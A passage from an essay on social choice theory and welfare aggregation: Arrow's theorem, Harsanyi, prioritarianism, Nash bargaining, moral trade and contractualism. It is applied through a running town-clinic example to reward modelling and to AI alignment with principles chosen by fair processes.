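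Standard training can even violate unanimity, which the Borda count satisfies. A real reward model scores every response with the same parameters, so improving its fit on some comparisons can worsen it on others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features will sometimes rank a response below one that every rater likes less. The proof does not show that this happens often in the AI systems people use.

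Any set of scores must also disagree with at least one majority in a cycle. An alternative is a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities chosen so that no other option or lottery would get more votes than it on average. In the town example, it gives A a 50 percent chance, B 20 percent and C 30 percent, so B, the Borda winner, is the least likely choice. Nash learning from human feedback is a related method that trains a model toward this kind of balance between responses. A lottery suits an AI system that answers the same controversial question thousands of times, because different users can get different answers, whereas a town that chooses a direction once would get only one draw.

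### What the theorem leaves open

The political scientist William Riker and his followers went too far when they took Arrow's theorem to show that the "will of the people" is an incoherent idea. A rule fails Arrow's test if it breaks a condition for even one possible combination of rankings, but many combinations cause no trouble. If members of group 3 ranked the directions C, B, A instead of C, A, B, then B would beat A by 60 to 40 and C by 75 to 25. It would be reasonable to call B the majority's choice, even though the same rule can produce a cycle with other rankings.

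The theorem also doesn't make all rules equally bad. Dictatorship and the Borda count each break only one of Arrow's five conditions, but few people would think them equally good ways to run a town. It matters which condition a rule breaks, how often, and whether people can exploit the failure. Residents may also care whether the procedure itself is fair.

Reasonable voting rules can still disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules produce three different rankings, each with a different winner. In the town, instant runoff, ranked pairs and the Borda count all put C last and disagree only about the order of A and B. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, C's win over A, and ranks the directions A, B, C. The Borda count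 ranks them B, A, C.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, but people can supply more information. Suppose each resident grades each direction out of ten, and the grades match the welfare figures in the town's table. The median grade is 7 for A, 6 for B and 5 for C. Ranking directions by their median grades meets versions of all of Arrow's conditions, and removing C wouldn't change the grades of A or B. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem doesn't cover grading.

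But grading works only if a 7 means roughly the same thing to everyone. The philosopher Michael Morreau has shown that a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies if people might grade by very different standards. Arrow had restricted his rules to rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. To choose between A and B on better grounds than the order of preferences, the town needs some way to compare its residents' gains and losses.

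## Adding up welfare and protecting the worst off

If the figures in the town's table measure everyone's welfare on one scale, the inspector can weigh gains against losses. Moving from B to A raises the welfare of each of the 65 members of groups 1 and 3 by 4, or 260 in total. It lowers the welfare of each of the 35 members of group 2 by 7, or 245 in total. The gains exceed the losses by 15. The utilitarian rule ranks options by total welfare, which is 645 for A, 630 for B and 535 for C, so A is best under that rule.

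This ranking can't produce cycles, and removing C wouldn't change the order of A and B. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) argues that using richer information of this kind is the most promising way around Arrow's theorem.

The utilitarian rule requires comparing people's gains and losses, but other rules require comparing their levels of welfare. Someone could be sure that a homeless resident is worse off than a banker without knowing which of them would enjoy a concert more. The maximin rule is based on levels and ranks options by how well off their worst-off members are. The worst-off group has a welfare of 2 under A, 3 under B and 4 under C, so maximin ranks C first, although C has the lowest total. To choose between the options, the town therefore needs a reason to add welfare up or not to, as well as these comparisons.

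### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi offered such a reason in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The premises of his aggregation theorem concern lotteries, such as a 30 percent chance of A and a 70 percent chance of B, and none of them refers to adding.

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory. She can rank any two lotteries, and her rankings are transitive. If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. And if she ranks C between A and B, some lottery over A and B is exactly as good to her as C.
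2. The social preferences obey the same axioms.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

The first premise is that each person has a utility function and ranks lotteries by their probability-weighted average utility. Her choices between gambles are evidence of what that function is. Suppose a member of group 2 is indifferent between C for certain and a lottery with a 3/7 chance of B and a 4/7 chance of A. Then C lies three-sevenths of the way from A to B on her utility scale. The table's figures of 2, 5 and 9 fit this, but so would 20, 50 and 90, because her choices determine only the relative sizes of the gaps.

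Harsanyi's conclusion is that the social utility function is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where each a is a person's weight and b is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The three premises allow weights of zero or less. *Measure of Morality* (2025) states separately the stronger condition that society prefers a lottery if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Adding this condition gives everyone a positive weight.

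An example with two residents, Ann and Ben, shows how the premises work together. In one outcome Ann has a utility of 10 and Ben has 0, in another they swap, and in a third they both have 5. Suppose society considers the two unequal outcomes equally good. If a coin toss decides between them, Ann and Ben each expect 5, so each is indifferent between the toss and the equal outcome. By the third premise, society is indifferent too. By the second premise, the toss is also exactly as good as either unequal outcome. So society must consider all three outcomes equally good.

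*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of one of these premises, the Pareto condition, still lead to a rule close to a weighted sum.

However, the theorem doesn't show that the weights are equal. If we multiply all of Ben's utilities by ten and divide his weight by ten, the social ranking stays the same, so a weight means nothing until we fix the utility scales. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a version of the theorem for very large populations. A town that counted group 1 ten times as much as everyone else would still satisfy Harsanyi's premises. Ruling this out requires the interpersonal comparisons that the theorem avoids.

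### Fair lotteries

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) illustrates his objection with a single kidney and two patients who have the same need for it, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think it is better to toss a coin than simply to give the kidney to one of them. But if it is equally good for either patient to get the kidney, the second premise implies that tossing a coin is no better than simply choosing one of them.

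The philosopher John Broome replied that we should describe the outcomes more fully. Losing because an official picked someone else may be worse for the patient than losing a fair toss. Once we count this, the toss leads to better outcomes and the case no longer counts against the premise. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this but doubt that it settles the matter, because someone still has to say how to redescribe the outcomes without contradiction. Also, if we can redescribe outcomes whenever the axioms give an unwelcome answer, the axioms may no longer exclude anything.

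Still, I think Diamond's defenders need a similar move. Suppose the coin picks the first patient. The official can now give him the kidney or toss again, and if tossing is always better than giving, she will never hand it over. To justify stopping, she has to say that the second patient has already had his chance. That makes the history of the toss part of the outcome, as Broome proposed. The theorem can therefore still hold in Diamond's case, but only if the welfare figures, or something alongside them, include how people came to win or lose, which the town's table leaves out.

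Bradley and Stefánsson also consider giving up the first premise. A 50% chance of a kidney might be worth more to a patient than half the value of a kidney. Two such chances would then be worth more in total than one certain kidney, and an official who added up the value of people's prospects would toss the coin. They find that the most commonly defended alternatives to expected utility theory give this result only with rather ad hoc assumptions, and that a theory that treats chances as goods in themselves does better.

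### Whether the numbers measure welfare

Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it had much to do with utilitarianism, and called the result "primarily a representation theorem". Harsanyi's utilities describe how people rank gambles, while a utilitarian wants to add up how well people's lives go, and the two could differ. Suppose everyone in the town is cautious, so that each person's utility for gambles is the square root of their welfare. A resident would then be indifferent between a welfare of 4 for certain and a coin toss between 0 and 16, although the toss offers an average of 8. B beats A by 246 to 242 if we add up these utilities, which is the sum Harsanyi's premises support, but A wins if we add up welfare, as the classical utilitarians wanted to do.

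The economist John Weymark developed the objection. The axioms concern only the order of preferences, and many sets of numbers can represent the same order. The social formula is a sum when we use Harsanyi's numbers, but not when we use certain others. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark 2005) argues that the theory is ordinal but the utilitarian conclusion needs cardinal utility, in which the sizes of the gaps between numbers are meaningful.

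Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer with a theorem that starts from an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by adding up welfare. They assume that she can extend this ranking to lotteries in a way that obeys Harsanyi's conditions, including respect for people's unanimous preferences. They then prove that the welfare numbers she adds must match the utilities people reveal in gambles. Any other observer who obeys the conditions must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the same numbers. They admit that this doesn't show the weights are equal.

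The argument depends heavily on the assumption about extending the ranking. In the town of cautious residents, no utilitarian could extend it, because she would have to evaluate gambles by their average welfare and the residents do not. A critic who thinks such residents are possible can therefore reject the assumption.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves questions whether there is anything to disagree about. We ordinarily speak of one life being better than another for someone, but this way of speaking may not determine whether one improvement is exactly twice as big as another. If it doesn't, "add up well-being" had no precise meaning before decision theory, and Harsanyi gave it one. On this view, he can't have confused his utilities with some other exact quantity, because there was none. Greaves concedes that Harsanyi established at most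 a weighted sum.

Her view is plausible for fine differences, but many people would insist that curing a migraine is more than twice as good for someone as curing a hiccup, whatever gambles they would accept. The inspector needs to know where the figures in her table came from. If they came from residents' choices among gambles, Harsanyi's theorem gives her a reason to add them up, with some set of weights. If they came from a questionnaire about how life is going, she needs a different reason.

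### Agreement for opposite reasons

The third premise is open to doubt, though it looks the safest because it applies only when nobody disagrees. People can agree on a choice because they disagree about both what it will do and what would be good. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor country with old crafts and a peaceful way of life, separated by a river from a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people want the old way of life to disappear and think a bridge would flood the country with foreign goods and ideas. The rest treasure it and think a bridge would only make things more convenient. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international organisation will pay for it. Mongin argues that this unanimity gives the organisation no reason to build.

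Such cases are easy to construct. Suppose Ann wants the town to grow and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a new market will make it grow. Ben wants the town to stay small and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it will, even with the market. If each gives the outcome they want a utility of 1 and the other outcome 0, the market has an expected utility of 0.8 for both, but one of them is certain to be disappointed. An observer who knew their reasons and gave growth a 50 percent chance would expect 0.5 for each.

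Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. Differing beliefs don't cause it in Harsanyi's theorem, because everyone there faces lotteries with the same known probabilities. But no one knows the probability that ten years of free bidding will leave the town with two dominant firms, and residents will disagree about it. Mongin describes a further theorem that if people differ in both beliefs and tastes, an observer who obeys the expected-utility axioms and respects every unanimous strict preference must copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. With a stronger Pareto principle, no such observer is possible. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces impossibility results for vaguer beliefs to the same cause, disagreements about tastes and beliefs that cancel out.

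One repair is to respect unanimity only when people also agree on the relevant probabilities and utilities. Mongin reports that this avoids the impossibility, but he shows that even shared beliefs can mislead. Ann and Ben each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, look at it privately and put it back. Each then says whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who has drawn a white ball will expect the other person to have drawn a black one, and so will say "odd". If both say "odd", an observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is two and their shared belief is wrong.

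Ann and Ben would have corrected themselves if they had heard each other's answers. So a town has more reason to defer to unanimous residents after they have pooled what they know. Until then, the inspector could still add up welfare using her own probability estimates, but she couldn't defend the result by saying it respects whatever residents all prefer.

### Degrees of priority

Adding up welfare and looking only at the worst off are the two ends of a range. Prioritarians hold that a gain matters more the worse off the person who receives it. One family of formulas covers the whole range:

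W = sum of n × u^(1−e) / (1−e),

where n is the number of people in a group, u is the welfare of each of them, and e measures aversion to inequality. When e is 1, log u replaces the fraction. A small gain for someone with welfare u counts in proportion to 1/u^e. So a gain for someone at 2 counts the same as one for someone at 10 if e is 0, five times as much if e is 1, and 625 times as much if e is 4.

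The values of W are hard to interpret, but we can convert them into what Bradley and Stefánsson call an equality equivalent. This is the level of welfare at which an equal distribution would be exactly as good as the actual one.

| Aversion to inequality | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0 (sum) | 6.45 | 6.30 | 5.35 | A |
| e = 1 | 5.21 | 5.81 | 5.14 | B |
| e = 4 | 2.81 | 4.42 | 4.72 | C |
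| e without limit (maximin) | 2 | 3 | 4 | C |

One way to choose e is to ask people for equality equivalents. If one resident has 2 and another has 8, what equal level would be just as good? An answer of 5, the average, means e is 0. An answer of 4 means e is 1, and an answer of 2.5 means e is about 4. These answers are evidence of what people consider fair, but they might change with the example.

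Another way to set e is to ask how cautiously someone would choose if she had an equal chance of being any resident. A cautious chooser would accept a lower average to avoid the worst positions. But if the welfare figures came from people's choices between gambles, they already reflect people's caution, and the town would count it twice. Economists' estimates of how much less an extra pound is worth to a rich person describe how money turns into welfare. That matters even to someone who simply adds welfare up, so the estimates don't give a value for e either.

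The town may not need an exact value of e, because B is best whenever e is between about 0.23 and 2.95. At those values, a small gain for someone at 2 matters between about 1.4 and 115 times as much as the same gain for someone at 10. I suspect most people who believe in priority at all would fall in that range.

But these results depend on where the scale starts. Adding 5 to every figure in the table wouldn't change the order of the totals, and C would still be best under maximin. With e at 4, however, the best direction would change from C to B, because 8 and 9 are proportionally closer than 3 and 4. So anyone who uses this formula has to say what a welfare of zero means, as well as how big a unit is.

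### The case for each rule

In his other argument for sums, Harsanyi imagines a self-interested person who chooses a direction knowing she has an equal chance of being any resident. This makes her impartial, because she can't favour her own group without knowing which it is. If she maximises her expected utility, she will choose A, which offers her an average of 6.45.

The usual objection is that one person can take a risk with her own future, but the town isn't one person. Under A, group 1's high welfare does nothing for the 35 people whose welfare is 2. A defender of sums can reply that our sense of unfairness mostly comes from cases about money. A pound usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so adding up welfare already favours giving to the poor, and giving them extra weight risks counting the same concern twice. This explains much of our sense of unfairness, but it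 doesn't defend A, because the table's figures are supposed to measure welfare after all such effects.

Prioritarians can say directly that group 2 has the stronger claim, but they have difficulty with risk. Suppose Ann and Ben can each have 6 for certain, or can toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 3. Each expects 6.5 from the toss, so both prefer it if the figures come from their choices among gambles. But with e at 1, a prioritarian ranks the outcome of the toss as only about as good as each having 5.5, and so will refuse the toss for them even though both want it.

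She can reply that either Ann or Ben will certainly end up with 3, a fact their expectations leave out. If she knew in advance who it would be, she would refuse the toss, and not knowing the name seems a poor reason to go ahead. The philosophers Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve have defended this kind of reasoning. It seems strong where losers will have a real complaint afterwards, and weaker where people knowingly accept small everyday risks, such as driving to the clinic.

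The best-known argument related to maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls. He also imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they would be, but thought they should not treat every position as equally likely. With so much at stake and no basis for probabilities, they would secure the best worst position, which in the town means C. (Rawls applied his principle to goods such as income and opportunity, not to welfare.)

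Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, objected that this would discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone who enjoys good fortune, even good health. Suppose a fourth direction for the town, D, gave everyone 4.1. D would beat C under maximin, although the 40 members of group 1 would each gain just 0.1 and each member of group 3 would fall from 8 to 4.1. Rawls's defenders reply that his principle is for choosing basic institutions, where such trade-offs rarely occur. That may be right about constitutions, but a town that caps bookings or charges for road space could face them every year.

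A guaranteed minimum keeps much of maximin's appeal. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to find the AI behaviour that maximises a weighted sum of utilities while limiting harm to any individual or group, and they treat maximin as a special case. If the town required that nobody fall below 3 and then maximised the total, it would choose B. If it set the minimum at 4, it would choose C. A minimum is easier to explain to residents than a value of e, but someone just above it has no more protection than the richest person in town.

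### Comparing one person with another

All these rules rely on figures that the inspector might have wrong. If members of group 2 feel everything twice as strongly as the table indicates, their figures become 4, 18 and 10, and B beats A by 945 to 715. Even an error of a little over 6 percent in their scale would put B ahead.

Giving every resident a scale from 0 for their worst direction to 1 for their best avoids the problem only by assuming that everyone has equally much at stake. A resident who slightly dislikes the noise of a new road would have as much influence as one who will lose his home to it. On these scales, A scores 60, B about 48 and C 40.

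In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng argues that people can do better than this, and revives an idea of the economist Francis Edgeworth. The unit is the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, and each unit counts the same for everyone. This would give the inspector something to count. However, a person who notices finer differences may not care more about them. A wine taster who can tell twenty vintages apart doesn't necessarily enjoy wine more than a friend who can tell two apart.

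Bradley and Stefánsson suggest starting from facts about people and their circumstances. How good a prospect is for someone depends on what it offers and on facts such as how vulnerable she is, many of which we can measure. The inspector could check how ill the members of group 2 are, how much pain a delay causes them and how well they recover. She could also ask residents how their lives are going and observe what they give up to avoid a delay. Hours are a better measure of this than pounds, because a rich resident can spend £100 without missing it, though a retired resident may also have more hours to spare than a nurse.

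Each kind of evidence can mislead, since residents may grade their lives by different standards or have learned to want very little. The inspector can be more confident when several measures agree, especially if their errors have different causes. She can also report a range, but if it allows for a 7 percent error, she can't tell whether A or B ranks higher under the utilitarian rule.

Statistical models of choice can hide a comparison between people. In the model that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, a person's utilities reflect how consistently she chooses. Someone who picks one response over another 95 percent of the time has a utility gap about seven times as large as someone who picks it 60 percent of the time. If a developer adds up people's utilities with equal weights, a decisive person counts for more than a hesitant one, even if the hesitant one was just tired.

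Welfare comparisons probably get harder as the beings become less alike. *Increasingly vague interpersonal welfare comparisons* treats functionally identical brains as the easy case, because we can match each state of one with a state of the other. As the states that make up welfare become more different, the range of reasonable comparisons widens and may eventually have no limits. On this view, we can usually compare two neighbours within fairly narrow bounds, but the bounds for a person and a piece of software might be extremely wide.

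That matters because a few extra beings can reverse a close result. Suppose the town has 16 AI agents that have welfare, which is far from certain, and that each would have 1 under B and 0 under A or C. B's total rises to 646, one point more than A's. If one unit on an agent's scale is worth half a unit on a human's, A's total is higher again.

Giving priority to the worse off makes the agents more influential. Under maximin, a single agent is enough to make B best, because the lowest welfare in the town is now 0 under A and C and 1 under B. If the agent would exist only under B, B's lowest welfare falls from 3 to 1, and C is best, as it was before the agent was counted. So under maximin, the direction of a town of 100 people could depend on whether a single program sits idle with a welfare of 0 or doesn't run at all.

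## Bargains and fair procedures among people who keep disagreeing

The inspector can't compare residents' welfare precisely enough to choose between A and B by adding it up, but the town may not need her to. Divorcing couples often agree on who gets the house without agreeing on who ruined the marriage. The three groups might likewise find a direction they can all accept, even if they disagree about which is best. "Accept" could mean only that each group prefers that direction to no agreement, but a desperate person can accept terms in this sense and still have good reason to resent them. "Accept" could also mean that nobody has good grounds to object.

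### Nash's bargaining rule

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash asked what terms parties will settle on when they can all gain from an agreement but want different ones. He described each party by its utility from each possible agreement and by its outside option, which is what it gets if the parties fail to agree. He then set four conditions on a solution:

- The parties leave no Pareto improvement to make.
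- Parties in interchangeable positions gain equally.
- The unit and zero point of a party's utility scale make no difference.
- If the parties would choose an agreement from a long list, they would also choose it from a shorter list that includes it.

Exactly one rule meets all four. It picks the agreement with the largest product of gains over outside options. For two parties with utilities u₁ and u₂ and outside options d₁ and d₂, it maximises

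(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

The proof assumes that the parties can also draw lots between agreements.

1. Take the agreement with the largest product. By the third condition, we can rescale the utilities so that both outside options are 0 and each party gets 1 from this agreement.
2. No available agreement now gives the parties more than 2 in total. If one did, they could draw lots with a small chance of that agreement and a large chance of the original one. The product of their expected gains would then be slightly above 1, but 1 is the largest product available.
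3. Imagine a longer list that contains every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less. The parties' positions on this list are interchangeable, so by the first two conditions they settle on 1 each.
4. The real list is part of the longer one and includes 1 each, so by the fourth condition they settle on that again.

Suppose each of the town's groups sends one negotiator. If all the outside options are 0, the product for A is 10 × 2 × 7, or 140. The table shows the products for this case and three others.

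| Outside options | A | B | C | Largest product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for every group | 140 | 162 | 160 | B |
| 3 for group 1, 0 for the rest | 98 | 81 | 40 | A |
| 2 for group 3, 0 for the rest | 100 | 54 | 120 | C |
| −1 for group 2, 0 for the rest | 210 | 180 | 192 | A |

The groups could do better by drawing lots. With outside options of 0, a coin toss between A and B gives them expected utilities of 8, 5.5 and 5, and a product of 220. The best lottery is the same toss with a 1 percent chance of C added. But residents may not accept a lottery for such a lasting choice.

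Nash's third condition removes the need to compare one person's welfare with another's. Doubling group 2's figures would put B ahead of A in total welfare, but it would double all three products, leaving their order unchanged. This is convenient for the inspector, but it means the rule would give group 2 no extra weight even if she could prove that its members felt everything twice as strongly.

The result also depends on who counts as a party. If each of the 100 residents negotiated separately, the rule would rank B first, A second and C last, as the priority formula does when e is 1. If group 3 sent two negotiators instead of one, C would win.

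Even people who agree to bargain can disagree about what a fair bargain is. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed replacing Nash's fourth condition. Under their rule, each party gets the same share of the most it could hope for. None of the town's directions achieves this exactly, but when the outside options are 0, C comes closest. Under C, the least favoured group gets 40 percent of its best possible result, compared with 38 percent under B and 22 percent under A.

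### Terms that follow bargaining power

Suppose a private clinic opens in the next town, and only members of group 1 can afford it. If the talks fail, they will use it and have a welfare of 3. Nash's rule now selects A instead of B, although the clinic doesn't change any resident's welfare under any of the three directions.

Group 1 could also get its way by threatening group 2. For example, it could threaten to have its members' agents flood the clinic's booking system if the talks fail, which would lower group 2's outside option from 0 to −1. A would then win without group 1 having to carry out the threat. Rawls denied that giving people what they can win by threats is a conception of justice.

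Still, terms that follow bargaining power give the people most able to leave a reason to stay. If the town chose C after the private clinic opened, group 1 would gain only 1 from the agreement and might abandon it as soon as the private clinic improved. Some outside options also seem to deserve respect. Few people think a nurse wrongs the clinic by using a second job offer to ask for more pay.

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to separate these cases in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He allowed bargaining to settle moral terms, but only from a starting point that excludes whatever people gained by making others worse off. That would rule out group 1's threat and probably allow its private clinic. However, someone still has to decide whether group 1 came by its money fairly, and the bargain can't settle this because it takes the money as given. So bargaining can't make an unfair starting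 point fair. It also gives nothing to people who have nothing to offer or withhold, such as the children who will live beside the noisy village road in fifty years.

### Moral trade

People can bargain over what they think is right as well as over what is good for them. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to fight global poverty, but eats meat and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth a small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. Both think the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

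Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. Even opponents can trade this way. In another of his examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. A colleague persuades them to give the money to the charity Oxfam instead. Suppose each believes that their own side's campaign is twice as effective as the other side's. Each then values the two original donations together as much as a single $500 donation to their own side's campaign. Both gain from sending the $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as in their own side's campaign.

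Such deals require two kinds of trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul has stopped eating meat, which she can check from time to time. She also has to trust that he wouldn't have stopped anyway, which is much harder to check, and Paul himself might not know. Ord thinks that friends, and people of known moral character, are best placed to trust each other about this. But strangers have made some moral trades too. During the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, several websites matched voters in different states. A supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely fought state could vote for the Democrat Al Gore, in exchange for a Gore supporter's vote for Nader in a state where the result was certain.

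Ord acknowledges that moral trade could reward bad behaviour. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord replies that people would stop making such offers if they strongly believed the offers made things worse. That may be too optimistic, because each buyer can do some good with her own trade even if all the offers together encourage more people to eat meat, just as each driver in Pigou's example saves time by taking the crowded road.

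A moral trade is also only as good as the traders' views. Two groups might make a deal that both consider an improvement but a third considers an outrage. Ord expects moral trades to benefit outsiders more often than harm them, as long as people of all views take part. But people who have nothing the others want can't take part.

### Reasons for people who disagree

Victoria and Paul can each end their deal at any time, and probably will if it stops serving their aims. Rawls used the term "modus vivendi" for an agreement that people keep only because it suits them. For example, two religious groups might tolerate each other while neither is strong enough to win, and stop when one grows stronger. Rawls contrasted this with an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different moral or religious reasons. Two townspeople might agree that the clinic should see the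 sickest patients first, one because she thinks God requires it and the other because he thinks it prevents the most suffering. Neither has a reason to abandon the principle just because their group becomes more powerful.

Gabriel considers human rights a promising candidate for a global consensus of this kind, because people have defended them within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But widely supported rights, such as those against violence, settle few questions about what to do, and support is weaker for rights that would settle more, such as rights to health care and other goods. He also discusses a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics, in which Anna Jobin and colleagues found convergence on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but substantial differences over what the principles meant and how to apply them. Companies produced the largest share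 of the documents, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia contributed few. Gabriel concludes that talk of a consensus may be premature. Agreeing on a word like "fairness" is easy, and all three groups in the town could sign a statement in favour of fair access to the clinic while still supporting different directions.

In Rawls's thought experiment, people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be or what moral beliefs they hold. This also removes their bargaining power, because people can't hold out for terms that suit their own group if they don't know which group that is. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would also want opportunities for human control and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who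 lose.

Nobody has chosen anything behind the veil, and the philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract. "You would have agreed to" is therefore a weak reason for the members of group 1 to give up A. The veil works better as a way to screen arguments. If group 1's only argument for A is that its members do best under it, that argument couldn't persuade anyone who didn't know which group she was in.

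T. M. Scanlon lets people keep their knowledge of who they are. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he proposes that an act is wrong if it violates any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. To apply the test, we compare individuals' objections one at a time, without adding them together. In his best-known example, a technician at a television station is receiving painful electric shocks, and his colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a football match. Scanlon thinks they must rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer's objection is as strong as the technician's.

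Scanlon gives no formula for the strength of an objection. One simple measure is how much better someone would fare under the best alternative. By that measure, the largest objection to A is 7, from a member of group 2 who gets 2 and could have had 9. The largest objection is 5 for B and 6 for C, so B is the hardest to reject. But if the strength of an objection depends on how badly off the objector would be, C is the hardest to reject. Scanlon would also allow objections about fairness or responsibility, which welfare figures don't capture. Critics complain that the theory's verdicts depend mostly on how "reasonably" is interpreted, because people who disagree about what is right will often disagree about which objections are reasonable too.

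### Better than no rule

Gerald Gaus also doubted that diverse people could share an ideal. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), he holds that a moral rule has authority over people only if each of them has sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer it to having no common rule on the matter. They needn't think it the best rule or share one another's reasons.

In the town, we can let residents' welfare stand in for their reasons. The worst-off group's welfare is 2 under A, 3 under B and 4 under C.

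| Value to everyone of having no common rule | Directions that pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C |
| 2.5 | B and C |
| 3.5 | C |
| 4.5 | None |

When having no rule is equally good for everyone, raising its value makes directions fail in order of how badly their worst-off group does, so the last one left is the direction maximin selects. The two no longer match if some groups do better than others without a rule. If having no rule were worth 5 to group 1 and 1 to everyone else, C would fail, and A and B would pass.

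The test may therefore seem to give group 1 its bargaining power back, but Gaus's version limits that power in two ways. It depends on what people have reason to accept, so bluffing doesn't help. And without a common rule, nobody has the authority to demand anything of anyone else. A slaveholder might say he prefers no rule to abolition, but without a rule he would have no right to demand that anyone return an escaped slave. Similarly, members of group 1 who preferred no rule couldn't complain if other residents' agents took appointments those members had booked.

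If several directions pass, Gaus doesn't expect people to select one by reasoning alone. He thinks they will settle on a rule as more of them come to follow it, since each prefers any surviving rule to having none. If no direction passes, residents could look for a mixture. Alternating between A and B every year would give the groups averages of 8, 5.5 and 5, assuming the switches did no harm. Every group would then have more than 4.5, although neither A nor B alone passes at that level.

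Requiring everyone to have their own reason to accept a rule can also block rules that people need. *Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* points out that calling an algorithm biased often implies a moral demand, such as a demand that someone correct it or compensate its victims. It argues that such demands need public justification, and that egalitarian accounts of bias should not be imposed on people. This protects people who reasonably understand bias differently. But if a lender had no reason of his own to accept any rule about bias, the borrowers he turned away would have no rule to appeal to.

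### Alignment with fair principles

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) apply the idea of justifiability to AI. They criticise the views that an AI should follow human intentions, or that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both views give too little guidance when an AI works in many domains and affects several parties, and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify the AI's actions to the people affected, who may have very different values. They propose that an AI should instead align with principles that come out of fair processes.

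The agent that holds three clinic slots for a resident who needs one carries out its user's intentions perfectly, and may also be helpful and honest. Whether it is harmless depends on what counts as harm to the people waiting. On Gabriel and Keeling's account, the agent is misaligned if a fair process would produce a principle against holding spare slots. Their definition of alignment therefore includes neighbours, whom a standard of faithfulness to one user leaves out. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) had taken a similar view of assistants, whose conduct concerns users, developers and society. It allowed the principles to vary with local customs and with the practice, so an agent that books concert tickets might follow different principles from one that books doctors' appointments.

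The methods developers now use may not count as fair processes. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on written principles. They argue that where people reasonably disagree, none of these methods gives us enough reason to think an AI's controversial answers are right or makes those answers politically legitimate.

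Arguably fairer processes can be slow. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old system used time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant was likely to add. Critics asked whether it discriminated against the elderly and whether it gave enough weight to urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, officials adopted a formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups praised. The process took 20 years. An AI company that releases several models a year could hardly wait that long for each set of principles, though it might be able to reuse one set for many models.

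### Disagreement about what is fair

Großmann grants that a fair process is a more plausible target than a single correct set of values, but objects that this only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. People disagree about fairness as well. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, for example, draws on John Broome's theory that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and defends adding randomness to algorithmic decisions. If one patient's claim to an appointment were three times as strong as another's, a weighted lottery would give the first patient a 75 percent chance of getting it. Someone who thinks the stronger claim should always win would call that lottery unfair. If the town needs a fair process to choose between these views, it will need another to choose that process, and so on.

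The town's choice of voting rule shows how this can happen. Instant runoff selects A and the Borda count selects B. If residents know this, anyone who prefers A will vote for instant runoff, which will beat the Borda count by 65 to 35. A beats B by the same margin, so the vote on procedures just repeats the vote on directions.

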